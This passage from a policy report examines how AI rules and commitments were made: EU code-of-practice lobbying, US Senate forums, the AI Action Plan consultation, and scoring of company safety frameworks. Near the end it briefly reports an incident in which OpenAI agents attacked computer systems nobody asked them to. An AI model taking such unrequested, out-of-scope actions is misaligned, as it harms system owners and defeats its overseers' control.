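| Google: require only "reasonable efforts" when checking the copyright status of datasets from third parties | Required reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Dropped the measure |
| Google: avoid performance indicators that distract from safety | Removed them | None |
| Google: reduce what companies must publish | Publication only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | Much the same |
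| Unsigned paper on the second draft: do not require "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Access through the company's own interface is enough after release | Companies still set conditions for access |
| Google and both unsigned papers: do not make outside assessment compulsory or too prescriptive | Kept it, with exceptions | Kept it, with exceptions |
| Unsigned paper on the third draft: make harmful manipulation optional | – | Still required |

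Companies were most successful on copyright and disclosure. The third draft matches Google's paper especially closely on "reasonable efforts", but any lawyer might suggest that stock phrase, and other companies also objected to the original measure. The chairs kept the principle of outside assessment, which CCIA and Google both opposed, but made exceptions. A provider can skip the assessment if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could become a large loophole if companies don't search very hard.

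Some changes went against the companies' interests. Besides the longer retention period for incident records, the chairs added a commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. They did so because EU whistleblower rules do not fully cover firms with fewer than 50 employees, as commenters had pointed out.

Companies also lobbied governments directly. An entry in the German lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), shows that Google sent a 102-page paper on the code to Germany's economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due. Member states sit on the AI Board, which would later help decide whether the code was adequate. Few charities could have produced a paper of that length for the ministry, let alone for 27 governments. The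 public knows about this paper because of a German law requiring lobbyists to register such documents, not because of the EU's drafting process.

### What the final code requires

The code has three chapters with 12 commitments, broken down into 40 measures. The transparency chapter has three measures and includes a form on which companies record how they built a model and what it can do. The copyright chapter's five measures include respecting signals that web crawlers should not collect material for AI training, and giving rights holders a contact for complaints. Both chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models.

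The remaining 32 measures are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. For such a model, a provider goes through these steps:

1. Write a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks, including the four required ones.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model and studying how people might use it, with help from outside evaluators unless an exception applies.
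4. Compare the results with the limits in the framework and decide whether to go ahead.
5. Add safeguards, protect the model from theft, and test again if necessary.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
7. Monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents.

A company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or fundamental rights. The code is much less precise about the fourth step. Each company defines its own acceptable level of risk, although the AI Office can challenge a weak limit.

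Some of this was already normal practice at leading companies, and the chairs noted that publishing safety frameworks and model reports was common in the industry. The code turns those practices into commitments that a regulator can check, so it may do more to stop companies from abandoning them than to change what companies currently do.

### Who signed and who refused

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. The duties began to apply the next day. The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

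Google signed the code. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but criticised its likely effect on European competitiveness. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

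Meta refused to sign any of it. In July 2025 it said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, almost the same objections it had made to the second draft. Either the concessions in the third and final versions did not address Meta's main objections, or the company did not intend to sign on any realistic terms. Taking part in the provider workshops did not commit a company to anything, and others on the reported list of invitations, such as Apple and Hugging Face, have not signed either. Nor have the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

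Companies that did not sign the code still have to obey the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The experience of xAI, which signed only part of the code, and Meta, which refused to sign, will show whether complying by "other adequate means" is harder than following the code. If it is easier, current signatories will have less reason to stay.

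### Two complaints to the European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman about the role of the contractors the Commission had hired to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

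All three contractors had ties to model providers. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several large providers, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The complaint argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules.

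Sources told the two campaign groups that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task matters most because thirteen part-time chairs could hardly read hundreds of long submissions line by line in a few weeks, so they might never have considered a point that a summary left out. The campaign groups did not show that any summary was biased. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to say what its tasks were. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

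Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, filed the second complaint in October 2025. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. Lagodinsky argued that the code breaks this rule by exempting companies that lack the energy data, Bertuzzi reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025).

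The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. Anjinho asked the Commission to explain that position and to meet her office by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that she later named the case among her ongoing inquiries. She does not appear to have published a decision since.

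Beyond energy, the inquiry raises the question of who can correct mistakes in the code. If the Commission is right, no public official can correct one faulty measure without rejecting the other 39. The 13 chairs who wrote the measures were independent experts with no continuing public role, so a citizen who thinks they misread the law has nowhere obvious to complain. Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision that would give the code general validity across the EU.

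### The Signatory Taskforce

On 30 January 2026, companies that signed the code founded the Signatory Taskforce, a standing forum with the regulator, to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in the Vademecum, so outsiders can see who belongs, whereas participants in the original drafting could not find out who the other participants were.

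The fourth meeting took place on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could help companies monitor them after release and assess systemic risks. The meeting also covered web crawling and the signals that rights holders use to keep their work out of training data.

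Companies and their critics had argued over both subjects during the drafting. One of the unsigned industry papers included a request for more freedom in choosing how to monitor released models, and Google had called some of the copyright opt-outs unworkable. The code settles these disputes only in general terms, so much depends on what the AI Office accepts as adequate monitoring or a valid opt-out signal. Signatories can now discuss such details with the office regularly. Writers and rights groups, who could at least vote on questions in the original working groups, are not members.

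Short summaries show the public which topics the meetings covered, but not which company argued for which interpretation. Closed discussion is easier to defend in these meetings than during the drafting, because companies may need to describe unreleased models or security problems. The AI Office could still publish the interpretations it settles on, with reasons, and invite others to respond.

A meeting with signatories cannot replace a public consultation where EU law requires one. But much of the day-to-day interpretation of a code requires no consultation, so the Taskforce may have the most influence on decisions that the public is not asked to comment on. Its role in future revisions will also matter. In the third draft, the chairs recommended a full review every two years, which would put the first in 2027, and suggested that the AI Office could propose a "streamlined process" for it.

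### The 2026 code on AI-generated content

The Commission followed much the same procedure for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent chairs again led working groups and took written comments from hundreds of participants, and they presented their second draft to the AI Board on 20 March 2026, according to the Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*.

There were two modest differences. The third version was final, so participants had one fewer draft to comment on. A round of meetings and workshops that spring also brought together AI providers, other companies, civil society and academics, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*. Mixed workshops let each side hear and answer the other's claims, although they do not rule out private meetings.

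This code is also voluntary and supports legal duties, which apply from 2 August 2026. It is open to companies that provide generative AI and organisations that use it. The Commission and the AI Board have recognised it as an appropriate way to show compliance, according to NEMO's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

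## The US Senate's closed forums and the open call on the AI Action Plan

The EU wrote its code to fill in the details of an existing law. The United States had no comparable law, so its policymakers were still asking what the government should do about AI. In late 2023 four senators put that question to more than 150 invited experts in nine private sessions. In early 2025 the Trump White House asked the public a version of it and received over 10,000 replies.

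### How the forums worked

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first took place on 13 September and the last two on 6 December.

More than 65 of the 100 senators came to the first forum, mainly to listen, and the hosts kept the press out. Each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, according to Fortune (2023). The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reports that senators could submit written questions but could not question the speakers directly.

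Later sessions were shorter and allowed more discussion, but they attracted far fewer senators. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded who attended each one. Apart from the hosts, only two senators came to any part of the eighth forum, on the risks of advanced AI, and five came to the ninth, on national security. Congressional staff, who do much of the work on legislation, could also attend, but the forums were meant to educate senators.

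The public record of the forums is better than that of most closed meetings on AI. Schumer's office named the participants and published their written statements, including one from each of the 21 speakers listed in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Many participants also described the sessions to reporters. However, the statements were prepared in advance, and there is no public transcript of how participants answered each other.

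### Who attended

VentureBeat published the list of 22 people invited to the first forum, and Miller published the list for the national security forum. By main affiliation, they divide as follows:

| | First forum | National security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 10 | 10 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 1 |
| Think tanks and universities | 2 | 4 |
| Former executives and officials | 1 | 3 |
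| Unions | 3 | 1 |
| Other civil society groups | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

The table somewhat understates the industry's presence. It counts Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, under the think tank he chairs, and Bill Gates as a former executive. The senators' list for the first forum has 31 names, because nine organisations, five of them technology companies, brought a second person.

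Several of the other forums were more balanced. Five of the 15 participants in the workforce session came from unions. Miller counted 108 people over the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia.

The imbalance seems to have affected the national security session. Schumer opened it by stressing competition with China and put the first questions to Schmidt. Most of the technology companies then asked for more government funding, according to Miller's sources, while the dangers of military AI received little attention. The two civil society groups, the ACLU and the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that national security agencies were exempt from many AI safeguards. Matthew Biggs, the only union leader there, argued for strict oversight of any spending. Schmidt, Alex Karp of the defence software company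 Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association had also attended the first forum.

### Why the doors were closed, and who objected

Schumer said ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not suit a subject as complex as AI. He wanted experts "talking to one another" while senators and their staff listened. In his *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he called the participants "a very balanced group" and said legislators' job would be to "listen and learn".

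The following year, the four hosts wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other candidly. This is the closest they came to explaining why reporters had to stay outside.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's leadership team, objected before the first forum began. If technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, she told the Washington Examiner, they could do it "out in public, not behind closed doors". Afterwards she complained to Raw Story, "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions." Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had written to Schumer in June to object to earlier closed briefings. It argued that if senators had identified risks from AI, they should put them on the public record.

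Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who spoke at the second forum, told VentureBeat that the closed format made discussion more direct but less accountable. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* suggested that it could also let lawmakers ask basic questions without fear of looking uninformed. But lawmakers could not ask questions aloud at the first forum, so closing it reduced public scrutiny for little benefit.

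It did not give the speakers much confidentiality either. That same day, an anonymous participant told reporters that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, had opposed licensing AI models, which other companies favoured. Any executive worried about leaks had good reason to stick to prepared positions.

### Agreement and disagreement in the room

When Schumer asked the first group whether government should play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, but they agreed on much less beyond that. Some wanted a new agency and others preferred to rely on existing ones. FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* reports long arguments over how open AI systems should be.

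The eighth forum had the widest disagreements. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, said at least 10%, while several others said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also noticed that almost everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in AI, though they may just have been more optimistic about a technology they had chosen to work on. The two sides still disagreed after two hours of private discussion.

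Senator Young said before the seventh forum that he was surprised by how little participants disagreed about the role of government. He may have been right about the general principle.

### From the forums to the roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts published the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate roadmap. They presented it as "areas of consensus" for Senate committees to consider, but they inferred the consensus themselves from the discussions, and the experts did not vote on the roadmap or sign it. The roadmap rarely connects a recommendation to a particular forum.

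Its most specific request is at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. The senators took that figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired, rather than from the forums. On risk, the senators mostly encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" something. Two of those recommendations show how far an outsider can trace the forums' influence.

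The senators asked committees to consider whether the country needs a law against unauthorised use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice, "consistent with First Amendment principles". Both the idea of a law and the First Amendment condition match arguments made at the seventh forum. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had called for a federal right in voice and likeness and endorsed a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association had wanted stronger protection for free speech before his organisation would support the bill.

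Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2025 by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the White House supported, as IAPP notes. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on such images, but Congress was already working on the issue before the forums began, so they may have made little difference. The NO FAKES Act, which would create the broader right, does not appear to have become law.

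**Testing models before release.** At the first forum there was broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, according to the participant who spoke anonymously. At the fifth, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called for compulsory testing before and after deployment, similar to an environmental impact assessment. The four senators were more cautious in their roadmap, where they asked committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant" compulsory evaluation before release. The public record does not show whether companies asked for this more cautious approach or the senators needed it to agree among themselves.

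Congress does not appear to have enacted a general requirement of this kind. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

After the first forum, Schumer said that deceptive AI content in the 2024 election needed the quickest action. Senator Amy Klobuchar already had two bipartisan bills on political advertising, and Microsoft endorsed one of them, but Congress passed neither bill before the election.

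Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, responded to the roadmap with a "shadow report". They set out the rules they wanted and argued that the senators had put funding for the industry ahead of enforceable protections for the public. The complaint fits the text well, since the roadmap specifies an amount of funding but leaves most of the safeguards to committees. The senators could reply that four people from two parties had little chance of agreeing on detailed regulation, and that Congress usually leaves such details to its committees.

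### Ten thousand comments

The White House consultation was instead about strengthening American leadership in AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan for that purpose within 180 days. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for suggestions, including ways to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Anyone could reply until 15 March.

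The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments within a week of the deadline. In April the government published 10,068 comments, and later studies use that figure. The White House (2025) said the huge volume reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used AI to sort the submissions to the open call. It found that individuals sent 9,313 of them, about 93%. Over 90% of these were very short, negative and without substantive proposals, and around 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. About 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

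IFP then extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, such as power supply and data centres, and 605 concerned gathering evidence about AI's risks. Developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid gathering evidence about risks, ethics and civil rights as subjects. They concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad.

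*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), combined a close reading of 45 responses with an automated classification of the whole set. It found that companies wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws, while rights groups and many academics wanted bias audits, public oversight and ways to seek redress. Companies disagreed about export controls, which Meta opposed for models that anyone can download and Anthropic wanted for certain models. Anthropic also wanted compulsory testing if there was evidence that AI posed critical risks to national security.

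Carvão and colleagues assigned 9,318 comments to "civil society", a category that covered almost everyone outside the technology industry and venture capital, including individuals, governments, JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce. They discarded 485 comments, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

Similar filtering is common when people read public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI and kept 2,664 for analysis. Most of the excluded comments were under two pages long, and individuals had written about 80% of the short ones. This is reasonable for a researcher looking for evidence, and a busy official probably does something similar, but it excludes most of the people who respond to an open call before the analysis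 begins.

Tran and colleagues also tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. These counts don't measure whether the comments persuaded anyone. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Another study, of 854 rules, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

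### How far the plan matched the comments

The White House released its 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, compared it with the comments from 755 organisations and academics. The table shows IAPP's findings alongside those on individuals' comments and the companies' requests.

| Subject | What commenters wanted | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and energy | More investment and capacity | Agreed, and added faster permits with fewer environmental rules |
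| Education and training | More AI teaching and retraining | Agreed |
| NIST's voluntary framework | Many organisations wanted to keep or expand it | Kept it, but called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| State AI laws | Many companies wanted federal rules to override them | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Copyright | Nearly all individuals were worried about it; some companies wanted freedom to train on protected work | Did not mention it |
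| Privacy | Many organisations wanted a national law | Did not propose one |
| High-risk uses | Many organisations wanted safeguards | Set no general requirements |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |

The plan matched the companies' requests most closely. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* described the administration as ready to give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others nearly everything they had asked for, except copyright exemptions. This overstates how much Anthropic got, because the plan did not include the mandatory testing the company had proposed.

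The comments may not explain the close fit. The president had set the aim of removing barriers before anyone commented, so companies that shared the aim were bound to see much of what they wanted in the plan. They could also make their case through lobbying. The campaign group Issue One found that eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. More than 100 labour, environmental, civil rights and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI action plan" shortly before the official one appeared.

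The treatment of copyright is the clearest evidence that the number of people raising an issue had little influence by itself. Thousands of people raised copyright, but the plan did not mention it. When Trump presented the plan, he said that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, so officials had evidently considered the subject and sided more with the companies.

OSTP published the comments, as NIST does with comments on its drafts, but it does not appear to have explained which ones it accepted or why. Agencies must consider comments before issuing a binding rule, but the Action Plan was only advisory. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how governments handle public comments on AI, found a similar lack of explanation in an earlier US consultation on open models. Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed and said that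 citizens' comments had improved it, but did not identify any changes. Australia did better, linking particular concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group on AI safeguards.

### What the comparison can show

The forums and the open call differed in too many ways for anyone to attribute their results to the format. A Democratic majority leader wanted legislation that both parties could support, while a Republican White House wanted a plan for its own agencies. The forums might not have led to stronger laws if they had been open to the public, and the White House might have produced much the same plan if it had invited 150 experts instead of holding an open call.

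The Senate forums and the open call show that a large response to a consultation does not mean the respondents had influence, and that experts who meet in private will not necessarily agree. Even when experts do agree, legislators may not act. Participants in the sixth forum largely accepted that AI legislation needed privacy rules, and the senators' roadmap firmly supported a comprehensive federal privacy law. Many organisations asked the White House for such a law in 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed one.

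The forums let small groups address other participants directly, which the open call did not. A union leader with one of 21 seats could interrupt a discussion about spending billions on military AI, and the people asking for the money had to listen. An artist who sent OSTP a paragraph about copyright could not do this, nor could the roughly 9,000 other individuals who wrote in.

The agency running a consultation also strongly influences the answers by choosing the question. In autumn 2025 OSTP held another open consultation, on which regulations stood in the way of AI. It received hundreds of comments, and Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) described the consultation as a chance for the industry to tell the government "what not to regulate". Anyone could reply, but a group that wanted new safeguards first had to challenge the premise of the question.

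## Safety commitments agreed between companies and governments

The Senate forums and the AI Action Plan gathered advice for the US government. In July 2023, two months before the first forum, the Biden White House had obtained promises directly from AI companies. The British and South Korean governments did the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law obliges a company to make them. The companies that agree the wording also have to carry it out, so they have equally good reasons to make the commitments realistic and to make them easy.

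### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. The White House does not appear to have published a draft or asked for public comment, so outsiders cannot see what the companies rejected or weakened.

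*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later split the eight commitments into 30 scorable indicators. The last column shows how many indicators came from each commitment.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
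| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| 3. Security | Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 3 |
| 4. Outside reports | Reward people who find flaws | 2 |
| 5. Origin of content | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
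| 7. Research on social risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

Some of the promises are easier to check than others. Under the fourth commitment, companies should "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which anyone can check by reading the programmes' rules. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of anything other than abolishing those teams that would clearly break this promise.

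The commitments were also narrow in scope. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then available, so a company could sign without ever building a model they applied to. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one. This brought in smaller developers, but both versions excluded models already on the market.

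### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments and scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. A company got a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

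The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. Companies that signed earlier generally scored higher.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its models without describing how, because only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything, and a detailed description of its defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop their own models, so the commitment suits them poorly. They still think most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits.

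A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, stating what they did about each one. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order, and their text says they apply until regulation covers the same issues.

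### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in South Korea that Britain co-chaired, six months after it hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, the companies promised to write safety frameworks, inspired by those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Using existing frameworks as the model made the promise realistic, but it also left those three companies with little new to do.

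Twenty companies have signed, including three from China (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. The Chinese government did not sign the summit's own declaration, and two of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign the company commitments. Signatories promise to do the following:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
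2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it.
3. Explain what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.
4. If they cannot keep the risk below the threshold, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish a safety framework that covers all this.

The fourth promise is stronger than anything in the White House list, but it depends on the thresholds each company sets for itself under the second. A company that sets them high enough will never have to stop.

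The fifth is the easiest to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, Inflection and the French developer Mistral.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention a subject, 25% if it partially addresses it, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than optional wording ("we may consider").

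One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. They then took a weighted average within each of four areas and averaged the four results. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. OpenAI followed with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Median of the 12 companies | Best existing practices combined |
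|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows the score of a hypothetical company that matches the best result any company achieved on each criterion. Its overall score is 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting what its competitors have already put in writing. This is a more realistic standard for a young industry than matching nuclear power. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

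One of the 65 criteria covers whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it decides how much risk is acceptable. The criterion matters because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm if, for example, someone used its model to design a biological weapon. It belongs to the part of the assessment on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many of them used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, which leaves the public very little to comment on.

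Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to relax its standards.

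The scores do not measure what happens inside the companies. A careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers checked whether a threshold existed but did not judge whether it was sensible. They disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta beat Google DeepMind here by 21% to 20%, but another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

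OpenAI scored 83% for the White House commitments and 33% for its safety framework. These scores are compatible because the first measures whether the company did what it had promised, much of which was easy, while the second measures how much it promised, judged against a demanding standard.

Both sets of scores are now out of date. Anthropic, for instance, replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed with a new version in February 2026. The legal position has also changed since Seoul. The European code of practice, which several of the same companies signed, requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines make promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to violate.

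### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the second White House commitment, companies were to share information about risks through a forum. The largest developers use the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members at the time of the White House study were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they took the top six places. This does not show that membership makes companies more responsible, because the members are also among the richest companies in the field. Joining probably earned them points directly too, since two of the 30 indicators concern having such a forum.

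The Forum publishes technical reports on how to test models and manage their risks. One describes a test of whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with access succeed. The Forum has also described what its members' safety frameworks have in common, but it has not scored the frameworks.

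Judging by the White House text, companies might tell only each other about newly discovered dangerous abilities and the tricks people use to get around safeguards. There are sensible reasons to keep both private, since a working trick is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Wang and colleagues note that a company may not have the authority to publish what it has received from another company or a government. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether members warn each other promptly or hardly at all.

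### Competition law and agreements between rivals

Companies can share a testing method fairly safely under the law, but agreeing on a limit is riskier because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. If all the leading developers agree to delay their next model by six months, customers wait longer for a better product and no competitor can take advantage of the delay. The companies may be acting purely for safety, but to outsiders their agreement would look much the same as one made by a cartel using safety as an excuse.

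This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and in a recent incident a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

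- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust lawsuit filed about a week later. The suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

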